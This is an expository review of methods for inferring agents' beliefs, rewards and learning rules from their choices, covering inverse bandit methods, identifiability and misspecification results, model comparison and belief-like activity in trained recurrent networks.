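The weights come from a memory, which a neural network updates using the previous case, the decision and the outcome. Chan and colleagues learn this update from the data instead of assuming Bayes' rule, since people may overreact to recent or very bad outcomes. The update doesn't use information about the current patient, so the memory has to represent a general outlook and can't just store the answer for that patient.

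In the fitted model, the MELD score was the main consideration when it came into use in 2002, and its weight then declined. Its components became more important in the allocation study, but that study concerned a different decision, choosing a patient for an organ rather than accepting an organ for a patient. In the fitted model, a bad outcome after a refusal made another refusal less likely, and it shifted the threshold for refusing more than a good outcome did.

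Chan and colleagues tested the model's predictions by measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one. It did so 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a neural network that imitated the decisions with a fixed policy and 79.8% for a linear version. A method that assumed clinicians knew the true treatment effects scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing. The new model's average precision, another measure of how well a model picks out accepted offers, was 0.677, compared with 0.662 for the best alternative.

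The small gain over fixed policies shows that letting the policy change helps, but it doesn't show that outcomes caused the change. The data describe the policy of a whole treatment centre, so a change of staff could look like a clinician changing their mind. The model also updates its memory with a survival time that may not be known for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision, which clinicians would notice quickly.

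They also assume that clinicians always choose the option they currently think is best. Under this assumption, an agent that deliberately tries an option it thinks is worse, in order to learn about it, would seem to believe the option was good. Bayesian ICB partly avoids this problem, because an agent that draws its weights from an uncertain belief will sometimes try options that it doesn't expect to be best.

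### What learning reveals about rewards

Researchers often let people practise before recording them, so that learning doesn't distort the data. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that leaving the practice unrecorded can lose useful evidence.

In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. In the extreme case, each button gives either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning may press a button again because it gave them a fruit they like. If a liked fruit is worth 1, a disliked fruit is worth −1 and the softmax temperature is 1, then after getting an apple, an apple lover will press the same button again 73% of the time and a banana lover 27% of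 the time. Seeing one repeat therefore multiplies the odds that the person likes apples rather than bananas by 2.7.

Giles and Chan explain that a demonstrator that has finished learning repeatedly shows only what the best behaviour is. A learner reveals more, because each change in its behaviour reflects how rewarding it found what had just happened. They also built a task with four possible reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour once learning is finished. After 500 demonstrations by a learner whose choices were not too random, the observer was almost certain which reward function was right. A demonstrator that had finished learning gave the observer no information about which one it was.

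In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, a demonstrator that was still learning revealed more about its reward function than one that had finished learning when choices were noisy, and less when they were precise. The observer needs to know that the demonstrator is learning. When the observer assumed that a learner had finished learning, the probability it assigned to the true reward function barely rose above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning rule somewhat wrong did much less harm.

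All of these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer saw every outcome. If the observer in the fruit example couldn't see which fruit came out, they would learn nothing about the person's tastes from a repeated press.

### Discarding the early phase

Ignoring the learning phase can make sense when the aim is to find a good policy rather than to understand the agent. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) propose Two-Phase Suffix Imitation. The observer sees $N$ rounds of contexts and choices but no rewards, discards the first $T$ rounds, and finds the weights whose recommendations agree most often with the remaining choices.

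This works if, after round $T$, the learner's probability of error in any context is at most some $\eta(T)$ below one half. The optimal choice is then the learner's most common choice in every context, so the policy that agrees best with the learner is the optimal one. With $d$ features, $K$ options and $L = N - T$ remaining rounds, Kong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

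$$\text{loss} \le \frac{C}{1-2\eta(T)}\sqrt{\frac{d \log K \cdot \log L + \log(1/\delta)}{L}}.$$

The loss is the difference in expected reward per decision between the optimal policy and the observer's policy, and $C$ is a constant. Discarding more rounds lowers the learner's error rate in the remaining data but leaves less data. The first factor is $5C$ if the learner errs 40% of the time and $1.25C$ if it errs 10% of the time.

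Kong and colleagues show that when a learner improves at a standard rate, the observer can discard $N^\alpha$ rounds, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the observer's loss still shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d \log K / N}$. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner's own average loss shrinks at the same rate, even though the learner sees the rewards and the observer does not.

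In simulations with 50 features and 200 options, Kong and colleagues discarded about $N^{0.9}$ of the $N = 10{,}000$ rounds, or roughly 4,000. This recovered the true weights much better than imitating the whole record. With the best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, the observer did about as well as the learner. But the theorem for standard learners also requires the best option to beat every other by some minimum margin in all contexts. The simulated features vary continuously, so near-ties can occur and no such margin exists. The simulations therefore don't test the theorem under its own conditions.

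The discarded rounds contain most of the evidence about the agent's early assumptions. If one diagnostician starts out believing that a test is 60% accurate and another that it is 95% accurate, and both end up at 80%, their later choices will look the same. Kong and colleagues accept this loss because they want one usable policy, not a history of the learner. Their method also treats the learner's remaining errors as noise. If a false assumption still makes the learner choose wrongly in some contexts, the condition fails in those contexts and the observer may copy the mistake.

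In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer the differences between a learner's estimates of each arm's payout, using only rounds in which it is still exploring. The learner chooses each arm with a probability that depends on the arm's estimated payout and the learner's uncertainty. An observer who knows the learner's prior uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate its current uncertainty from the number of pulls, then use the choice probabilities to work out the differences between its estimates. The observer needs good estimates of those probabilities, which are easiest to get if the learner keeps its policy fixed for hundreds of pulls at a time.

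Once the agent has settled on an arm, very different beliefs produce almost the same choices. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 0.1, for example, an agent that thinks one of two arms is better by 0.5 will pick the other about once in 150 pulls. If it thinks the difference is 1, it will pick the other about once in 22,000. In 100 pulls, the first agent has about an even chance of never picking the other arm, and the second will almost certainly never pick it.

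This also limits what an observer can learn about the arms. Petriconi and colleagues cite a lower bound from *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) on the error in estimating an arm's true payout. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of times the learner pulls that arm. A good learner pulls bad arms so rarely that extending the record from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the bound for those arms by only about 30%. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole history from novice to expert to estimate the true rewards and the learned policy, but does not estimate what the novice believed.

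### Inferring the learning rule

A history of beliefs describes how one agent changed in response to one series of events. To predict how it would change after different events, an observer needs its learning rule. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) inferred such a rule from mice learning a new task. The mice had to turn a wheel to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen.

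The mouse's policy at any moment has two weights, one for the strength and side of the pattern and one for a general bias to the left or right. These set the probability of a rightward choice through a logistic function, the two-option form of softmax. After each trial, the weights change by

$$\Delta w_t = f_\theta(w_t, x_t, y_t, r_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input from the pattern, $y_t$ the choice and $r_t$ the reward. Earlier work chose a formula for $f$ in advance. Liu and colleagues used a neural network and trained it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version uses a recurrent network, which can also take earlier trials into account. In simulations, the simple network recovered a known rule that depended only on the current trial, but only the recurrent one recovered a rule that depended on past rewards.

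They then fitted the networks to some mice and predicted the choices of others. The total log-likelihood was −60,576 for REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule, −60,360 for the simple network and −59,892 for the recurrent one. The recurrent network's gain over REINFORCE is only about 1%, but statistical tests across mice clearly favoured it. Under the fitted rules, the mice changed their weights more after a run of rewarded trials. After an error, the weights changed in a direction that made the mice less accurate.

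An observer who inferred only a series of beliefs could see that a mouse got worse after errors, but not why. With the learning rule, the observer can attribute the decline to how the mouse responds to errors and predict that other mice will respond similarly. However, the weights describe what a mouse does with a pattern, not what it assumes about the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harmful updates might reflect forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, or a mismatch between their model and the mice.

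The added flexibility also makes the inference less certain. Networks trained from different random starting points predicted the choices about equally well but learned somewhat different rules, although the main features appeared each time. The method needs so much data that Liu and colleagues had to pool data across mice, and it assumes that the rule never changes. When they pooled data from simulated animals with different learning rules, the network recovered a rule in between those rules.

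## Telling rival explanations of the same behaviour apart

When Liu and colleagues trained their networks from different starting points, the networks learned somewhat different rules but predicted the mice's choices about equally well. More data might have shown which rule was closer to the truth. But some rival explanations predict the same choices in every possible situation, so no amount of data can tell them apart.

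### One policy, many planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

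Even if the observer knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching, every reward function is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$. For any reward function $R$, we can pick a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

Such a planner is a poor explanation, and the usual way to rule out poor explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that this makes matters worse, because we can build several absurd pairs from the policy with very little extra code:

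- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for any reward, and we pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves like this.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and we pair it with a reward $R_\pi$ of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
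- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and we pair it with $-R_\pi$. The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Every compatible pair, including the true one, already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. If $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the length of the few extra lines of code, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

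for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, and the same holds for the other two absurd pairs. No explanation can be much simpler than they are. The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to include why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

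We also cannot use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise what it used to maximise, the policy stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The diagnostician who stops testing at a lead of two might want to cure patients but overrate the test, or might want to misdiagnose as many patients as possible but choose the actions it expects to serve that goal least.

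The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express these simple constructions briefly, which seems a mild restriction. They also show that the problem remains if the measure of complexity includes the program's running time.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

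People often agree in their judgements of each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

The methods described so far all rely on such assumptions. Wu and colleagues chose a family of POMDPs and assumed that the agent plans well within it, while Reddy and colleagues set the goals themselves. The opening section's remedy was to tell all the hasty diagnosticians that the test is 70% accurate, and this needs an assumption too. A complete policy already includes what a diagnostician would do after hearing the news, so the absurd explanations also fit that behaviour. If a diagnostician starts waiting for a lead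 of three, the news may have corrected a false belief, or it may have changed what the diagnostician wants. We choose the first explanation because we assume that facts about a test change people's beliefs about it and not their desires.

Few people would dispute that assumption, and a researcher studying a simple task with known rewards may need only a few more like it. The theorem is a much bigger problem for attempts to infer both a person's planner and their values from everyday behaviour alone. It shows that the assumptions must come from a source other than the behaviour, but not how many are needed.

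One way to tell rival explanations apart is to look inside the agent. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in either case, though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody has labelled those parts in a brain.

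### A small error about the environment

An observer who makes assumptions can also make the wrong ones. Suppose a researcher uses a behavioural model $f$ to relate rewards to policies, but the agent's behaviour really comes from a different process $g$. If the agent's true reward is $R^*$, the researcher will infer a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate work out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the researcher's model of it before the inferred reward and the true reward have different optimal policies. If the researcher assumes strictly optimal behaviour, any departure removes the guarantee that the two rewards share optimal policies. If the researcher assumes softmax choice, the guarantee holds as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other, even if its mistakes don't follow the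 softmax formula.

None of the standard models is robust to an error about how much the agent discounts later rewards or how its actions change the environment. An agent with a false model of its environment causes the second error, because it plans with that model while the researcher uses the true one. The result generalises the example of the diagnostician who overrated the test, whose false belief looked like a lower penalty for misdiagnosis. More data would not help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data.

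That analysis counted any difference in the optimal policies as a failure, so it left open whether a small error about the environment leads only to a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Even when the error about the environment is very small, the researcher has no guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart.

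Putting numbers into a version of one of their examples shows why. A button leads to outcome A or outcome B. The agent thinks the chance of A is 50%, but it is really 51%, and the researcher uses the true figure. The agent values A at 201 and B at −199, so it thinks a press is worth 1 and chooses a safe option worth 3 instead. At the true odds a press is worth $0.51 \times 201 - 0.49 \times 199 = 5$, so a better-informed agent would press. The researcher sees the agent decline and concludes that a press is worth less than 3 to it. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would never press the button, although pressing would serve the agent better.

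If the agent believes the chance of outcome A is $p$ when it is really $q$, it misjudges the value of a press by $(q-p)(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of the two outcomes. In the example, that is $0.01 \times 400 = 4$. If the outcomes differed by only 20, the same false belief would shift the value by 0.2, too little to reverse a choice between options that differ by 2. The worst cases involve large gains and losses that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might exclude such cases, but the researcher would have to be sure that the set still contained the true reward.

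When the stakes are high, the same sensitivity makes it easier for a researcher who knows the rewards to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. For example, if A is worth 201 and B is worth −199, an agent that values a press at 1 must think the chance of A is 50%, and one that values it at 5 must think it is 51%.

### Expecting change or forgetting

Known rewards do not settle every question, because two agents can want the same thing and still process evidence differently. A nearly undecided gambler who assumes a hazard rate of $h$ carries only about $1-2h$ of the old log-odds into the next pull. At a rate of 0.1, this gambler therefore behaves like one who has no opinion about swaps but forgets a fifth of the accumulated evidence between pulls. We can write this leaky memory as

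$$L_n = 0.8\,L_{n-1} \pm \log 4,$$

with a plus for evidence that the left arm is better and a minus for evidence that it is worse.

Suppose both gamblers win once on the left arm. Before the next pull, the one who expects swaps is 74% sure that the left arm is better, and the forgetful one is 75% sure. If that pull loses, their confidence falls to 42% and 43%, so both switch.

After five wins, their beliefs are much further apart. The gambler who expects swaps is never more than 90% sure before a pull, and switches after the second loss, as before. The forgetful gambler's confidence can exceed 90%. Five wins bring the log-odds to 4.66, which is 99% confidence, and the next three losses reduce them to 2.34, 0.49 and −1.00, so this gambler switches after the third loss.

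The table shows how many losses in a row make each gambler switch. The last column is for a gambler who forgets 30% of the evidence between pulls instead of 20%.

| Wins before the losses | Assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 | Keeps 80% of the evidence | Keeps 70% of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 13 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 14 or more | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If winning runs in a task never last longer than three pulls, we can't use it to tell whether a gambler expects swaps or loses 20% of the evidence. If choices are random, tasks differ only in how well they separate the two explanations. With softmax choice at a temperature of 0.1, the gambler who expects swaps stays with the left arm after one win and one loss 31% of the time, and the forgetful one does so 34% of the time. We would need about 1,300 repetitions of that choice to reach odds of about 20 to 1 in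 favour of the right explanation. After five wins and two losses, the figures are 10% and 76%, and three repetitions would be enough.

The last column shows why an explanation should be compared with more than one version of its rival. A gambler with a leak of 30% switches after exactly the same loss as the one who expects swaps, however long the winning run. A researcher who ruled out only a leak of 20% might therefore wrongly conclude that the gambler expects swaps.

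Glaze and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment with stars and triangles. They compared their Bayesian model with a leaky memory and a model that adds up all the evidence but stops at a ceiling. The leaky memory is most like the Bayesian model when evidence is weak, and the ceiling model is most like it when evidence is strong. The Bayesian model fitted better than the leaky memory for 34 of the 48 people. It also fitted better than the ceiling model for 34 of the 48, but typically by only about 1 point on a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where a difference below 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

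To interpret that margin, the researchers simulated people who followed the Bayesian model and people who followed the ceiling model, then fitted both models to each set of results. The model that had generated the data came out ahead by only about 1.4 points each time. The small margin in the real data is therefore about what they should expect even if the Bayesian model is right, because this task can barely distinguish the two models.

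The choice of model also affected the conclusions about people's beliefs. When the true rate of change rose by 0.1, the rate people acted on rose by about 0.04 according to the Bayesian model, but by only about 0.01 according to the leaky memory model. A researcher who fitted only the leaky memory model would have thought people hardly adapted.

Their second task, with moving dots, made the models' predictions differ more because it varied both how clear the motion was and how often it reversed. A person who expects reversals should seem to forget faster when the motion is clear, since clear evidence quickly raises their confidence to the ceiling, whereas a simple leak should not depend on clarity. Glaze and colleagues found that how quickly old evidence faded depended on both the clarity of the motion and the frequency of reversals, as the Bayesian model predicted.

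### What other evidence can settle

Rawat and Rust explain by counting why ordinary records contain too little information. In an environment with 10 visible states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1. But there are 30 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state, so the researcher needs at least 10 restrictions to determine them from the policy. Inferring where the agent thinks each action leads adds another 270 unknowns. They warn that a model with the wrong restrictions can fit the policy perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and wrong predictions for a changed environment.

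Observing the agent in a second environment provides another 20 probabilities, but this helps only if it adds fewer than 20 unknowns, so something has to stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if its actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. In that case, the rewards stay the same and the agent knows how both environments work. Reddy and colleagues instead changed the known goals and kept the controls, and the player's beliefs about them, the same. A researcher who suspects a false belief about the environment should also change the goals, since changing the environment could change that belief.

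Observing the agent in more environments doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairings of a planner with a reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce the agent's policy in every environment. More environments help only once we assume that the agent plans reasonably well.

If we know the reward, we can rule out unusual preferences as an explanation of the behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues could separate optimism from a reluctance to change beliefs only because they had fixed the reward. But knowing the reward does not tell us which of the gamblers expect swaps and which forget, because they all want to win.

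For those gamblers, changing the rate at which the arms swap is more useful. A fixed limit on memory should make old evidence fade at the same speed in every block of trials, whereas an expectation of change should make it fade at a speed that depends on how much change the agent has seen. In Glaze and colleagues' experiment, a model with a separate hazard rate for each block fitted better than one with a single rate for 43 of the 48 people. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* uses the same approach, with a separate assumed rate for each condition.

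This rules out a fixed memory limit as the whole explanation, but people might adjust how much they forget. Very high switching rates provide a stronger test. If the source switches 90% of the time, $1-2h$ is −0.8, so evidence that the source is now on the left should make someone expect it on the right next time. Forgetting can't explain this reversal because it only weakens beliefs. In experimental blocks with switching rates as high as 95%, people's choices swung back and forth as the Bayesian model predicted. When the source switched and then stayed where it was, people were less accurate two trials after the switch than one trial after it.

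A researcher can also use a prior, which gives some parameter values more weight before seeing any data. Skalse and Abate explain that if the true reward has a 95% chance of being in some set, and the behavioural model is robust for all rewards in that set, then the inference is sound with at least 95% probability. But the prior is only as good as the reasons for it. Suppose a researcher starts by believing that a hazard rate of 0.1 is four times as probable as a 30% leak, and sees only strict choosers who win for a while and then lose until they switch. The odds will still be four to one after a million records, because both explanations predict those records equally well.

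When none of this is possible, the researcher can keep every explanation that fits the behaviour and work out which actions they all allow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach.

### Recovering parameters that are already known

The fitting procedure may fail even with a good task and sensible assumptions. Wu and colleagues checked theirs by parameter recovery, using a forager whose parameters they had set. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of test in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* to check a method for agents whose parameters change over time.

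The researchers simulated 2,000 learners choosing between two arms. Each learner had a learning rate and a temperature, and both could jump to new values at any trial. They trained a recurrent neural network to infer the current parameters from the learner's choices and rewards, then tested it on 30 new learners whose parameters jumped, drifted or stayed the same.

The network's estimates of how randomly choices were made were more accurate than those from either a standard fit with fixed parameters or a Bayesian method that lets parameters drift. Its estimates of the learning rate were slightly, but not significantly, better. It also predicted the next choice best of the three.

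The network then predicted the choices of 101 people, about two thirds of whom had bipolar disorder or depression, and again did better than the model with fixed parameters. But a different network, trained directly on human choices without any theory of learning, did better still. People's behaviour therefore contained patterns that this learning model could not express, even with parameters that changed from trial to trial.

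The successful recovery test could not have revealed that, because the simulated learners all followed the model. When the model is false, parameters that can change freely may shift to compensate for its errors. A researcher could then mistake a missing part of the model for a change in how the person learns.

Recovery also depends on the task and the amount of data. A procedure that works with 1,000 trials may fail with 50, and one that works for gamblers with long winning runs may fail for gamblers with short ones. The most informative check is to simulate data from every rival explanation and fit all of them to each simulated dataset, as Glaze and colleagues did. If the wrong model often fits best, the researcher knows before collecting any data that the experiment can't reliably tell the explanations apart.

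### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Comparing models on choices that the researcher did not use for fitting prevents a model from ranking first just because it has more parameters. But it only ranks the models the researcher included. If the best of them predicts 70% of an agent's choices, the other 30% might be noise or might follow a rule that nobody has thought of.

In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar propose a way to tell whether a model's errors come from noise in a person's choices or from something the model leaves out. They fit a recurrent network that makes no assumptions about how people decide, and treat its accuracy as an estimate of how predictable the person is. If the network predicts new choices much better than the researcher's model, the model is probably missing something. If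 the two do equally well, the model's remaining errors are probably noise.

The researchers tested the network on 300 simulated agents, 100 for each of three theories of behaviour. In each group, the network predicted the agents' choices better than any model except the one that had generated them. The researchers then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of the theories and had to decide, for each agent, whether that theory was right. The laboratory would decide correctly about 86% of the time by checking whether the network predicted better than the theory, and about 70% of the time if it used logistic regression, a simpler method, instead of the network.

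They also found a second sign of noise. During training, a network first learns real patterns, then starts to memorise accidents in the data, which makes its predictions for new choices worse. This happened earlier for noisier agents. The correlation between the amount of noise and the best time to stop training was between 0.62 and 0.74 in absolute value, depending on the theory.

Among 54 people, a well-known model of learning predicted the choices of those with lower IQ scores less accurately. Either these people were using a different strategy, or they were following the same one less consistently. A neural network predicted choices better than the model on average, but its advantage did not depend on IQ. The best time to stop training the network also came earlier for people with lower scores. Ger and colleagues provisionally conclude that these people's choices were noisier, not that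 the model described their strategy less well.

The network can find only what the data allow it to learn. If a person follows a rule that would take thousands of choices to learn, a network trained on a few hundred will treat the rule as noise. The same happens if the person is reacting to something the researcher did not record. Here, the researchers trained and tested the network on sessions that were months apart, so a person who changed strategy in between would also have looked noisy. If the network outperforms the model, that is good evidence that the model is incomplete, but equal performance is weaker evidence that the model is complete.

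### Running the fitted model by itself

A model can predict held-out choices well and still describe an agent's behaviour poorly. Suppose a player chooses between two arms that swap payout rates after 50 of 100 trials. The player chooses the left arm for the first 53 trials and the right arm for the rest. A model that doesn't use rewards and just predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if we use the model to simulate choices, they will switch arms about once every 99 trials, at times unrelated to which arm has the higher payout rate.

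The prediction test hides this failure because it gives the model the player's real history at every step. Once the player has switched, the model only has to copy the player's recent choices. In a simulation, the model has to find the reversal without that history.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, applied both tests to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers had proposed using it to simulate participants when planning new studies. In a reversal task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's training had included similar tasks.

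Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama 3.1, the language model its developers built it from. But when Centaur played the game itself, it shifted only weakly to the better arm after the reversal, and its behaviour varied widely between runs. In some runs it kept choosing the original arm until the end, and in others it chose each arm about half the time. Llama 3.1's own play looked more like a normal reversal.

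The recorded choices in this test came from a simulated learner, so the comparison does not directly measure how well Centaur predicts people in this game. It does show that how well a model predicts choices can differ from how well it simulates them. The researchers did use human data for a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted those choices about as well as a specialised model of learning did, but it did not show the effect when it played by itself. In a card-sorting task that was not part of its additional training, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation.

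A poor simulation does not show which part of a model is wrong. Each choice affects the model's next observation, so small errors can build up and lead the model into situations that never occurred in the data. A model can also simulate behaviour well and still be wrong. The copy that Wu and colleagues made of their forager behaved much like the original despite having the wrong parameters.

Simulation is most useful when researchers run rival models side by side to find a history after which they predict different choices. After any winning run, the gambler who assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 and the one who forgets 30% of the evidence switch arms on the same loss. But suppose each wins five times on the left arm, loses twice, moves to the right arm, wins once there and then loses once. The gambler who expects swaps still thinks the right arm is slightly better and stays, while the forgetful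 one goes back to the left. An experimenter who controls the outcomes could arrange that sequence.

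## What the method recovers from trained recurrent networks

An experimenter can show a trained neural network any sequence of outcomes, then reset it and run the same sequence again. The network also outputs the probability of each action, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate it from repeated choices. It took about 1,300 repetitions to distinguish the gambler who expects swaps from the forgetful one after one win and one loss. If both gamblers were networks, an experimenter could read their slightly different choice probabilities after a single run.

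A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its activity, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation: $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, o_t)$. Bayes' rule updates a belief state in the same form, so a recurrent network could store a belief state in its activity, though its design doesn't require it to.

### How training statistics become assumptions

Suppose we train a network to predict how much reward is coming, and penalise the square of its error. For any history of observations, the prediction with the smallest average error is the average reward that followed that history in training:

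$$\hat V(\text{history}) = \sum_s P_{\text{train}}(s \mid \text{history})\, V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected reward from hidden state $s$, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the probability that a Bayesian observer who knew the statistics of the training environment would give to $s$. The network doesn't need to be given these probabilities, because the average over training episodes already reflects them. Similarly, for a network trained to maximise reward, the policy that earns the most reward across its training episodes is the optimal policy for the POMDP that generated them.

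If the network's weights then stay fixed, it keeps assuming those statistics in any new environment, even one where they are wrong. A perfectly trained network whose training arms swapped with probability 0.1 would switch needlessly on arms that never swap and win slightly less often than it could, like the gambler with the same assumption. A network trained on arms that never swap would eventually do no better than chance on arms that do.

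An observer cannot always infer a single training rate from the behaviour, because training often includes more than one. Suppose the arms never swap in half of the training episodes and swap with probability 0.1 in the other half. An optimal agent then has to infer which kind of episode it is in. After five wins and two losses on the left arm, a Bayesian agent that knows this training distribution would be 68% sure that the arms swap in this episode, but would still give the left arm a 53% chance of being better on the next pull. It would therefore stay with the left arm and leave only after a third loss.

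A gambler who assumes a single rate of 0.01 also leaves after the third loss. An observer who fitted one fixed rate to this record could therefore infer a rate of 0.01, which no training episode had. After several hundred pulls, the network would be nearly certain which kind of episode it was in and would act on a rate of either 0 or 0.1. Its behaviour would change even though its weights and its assumptions about which episodes are possible stayed the same.

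Some tasks have several hidden variables that change at different rates. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues studied networks on a task with two hidden variables, whose timescales differ by a factor of 10 to 100, in *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (2020). Someone fitting an assumed model to such a network would need to allow for both timescales.

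This argument applies to a network that has learned its training task as well as possible. A real network may learn it less well because it is too small or its training stops too early. It may also be given histories that never occurred in training, and we can't use the argument to predict its behaviour there because there are no episodes to average over.

### A reward that never comes

An experiment with missing rewards shows what can happen in that last case. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A drop of liquid follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, on every trial in Task 1 and on 90% of trials in Task 2. The networks had to predict future reward and received no information about the tasks' hidden states.

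A Bayesian observer stays certain in Task 1 that the reward is coming, but in Task 2 the observer starts out 90% sure and becomes less sure while waiting. If the reward hasn't come by the time half of all delivered rewards would have, the probability that it is still coming is $0.45/0.55$, or 82%. By the time nine tenths would have come, the probability is 47%. A late reward should therefore be less surprising than an early one in Task 1, because the observer knew it had to come soon, and more surprising in Task 2.

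In the mice, dopamine neurons responded less to the reward after longer waits in Task 1 and more after longer waits in Task 2. The networks' prediction errors, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, showed the same two patterns. After training, the networks' outputs gave prediction errors nearly identical to those of a model that computed the Bayesian beliefs explicitly.

Hennig and colleagues then gave both groups an odour that no reward followed, which the Task 1 networks had never encountered. They measured how long each network's activity took to return to the resting pattern it held between trials. The last possible reward comes 14 time steps after the odour. Most Task 2 networks returned to rest soon after that, as an observer who knows that rewards are sometimes omitted should. Every Task 1 network took longer than every Task 2 network.

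The Task 1 networks thus kept acting on their training statistics in a situation where those statistics were false. Some waited much longer than others, and two had a second resting pattern in which they could wait indefinitely. If a reward is certain to arrive by step 14, Bayes' rule is undefined at step 15, so training left each network's behaviour there to chance. We can predict from the training distribution that these networks would wait too long, but not how long they would wait.

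A third task showed a similar limit. Trials came in blocks of five, and each block's reward size, small or large, was drawn afresh, so the network had to remember which kind of block it was in. Between trials, its activity settled into one of two states, depending on the block. These states stayed separate over gaps as long as the longest in the training data, but over longer gaps they merged and the network lost the information about the block. An exact Bayesian observer who knew that blocks change only after a set number of trials would have retained that information.

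### What decoding a belief shows

Hennig and colleagues checked whether the networks' activity resembled beliefs by predicting the Bayesian belief at each moment from a weighted sum of the activity. They fitted the weights on some sessions and tested them on others. The weighted sums explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training.

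The figures for untrained networks are surprisingly high. A randomly connected recurrent network responds to each input with complex activity that continues after the input ends, and with enough units a decoder can often reconstruct the desired signal from that activity. With well-chosen random connections, untrained networks supported reward predictions nearly as good as those from trained networks, and a decoder could also read beliefs from them. Decoding a belief from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

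The timing of the activity better distinguished trained networks from untrained ones. In both tasks, an observer should return to rest later after an odour than after a reward, because the longest wait for a reward exceeds the shortest gap between trials. Every trained network did this, whatever its size, and the untrained ones did not.

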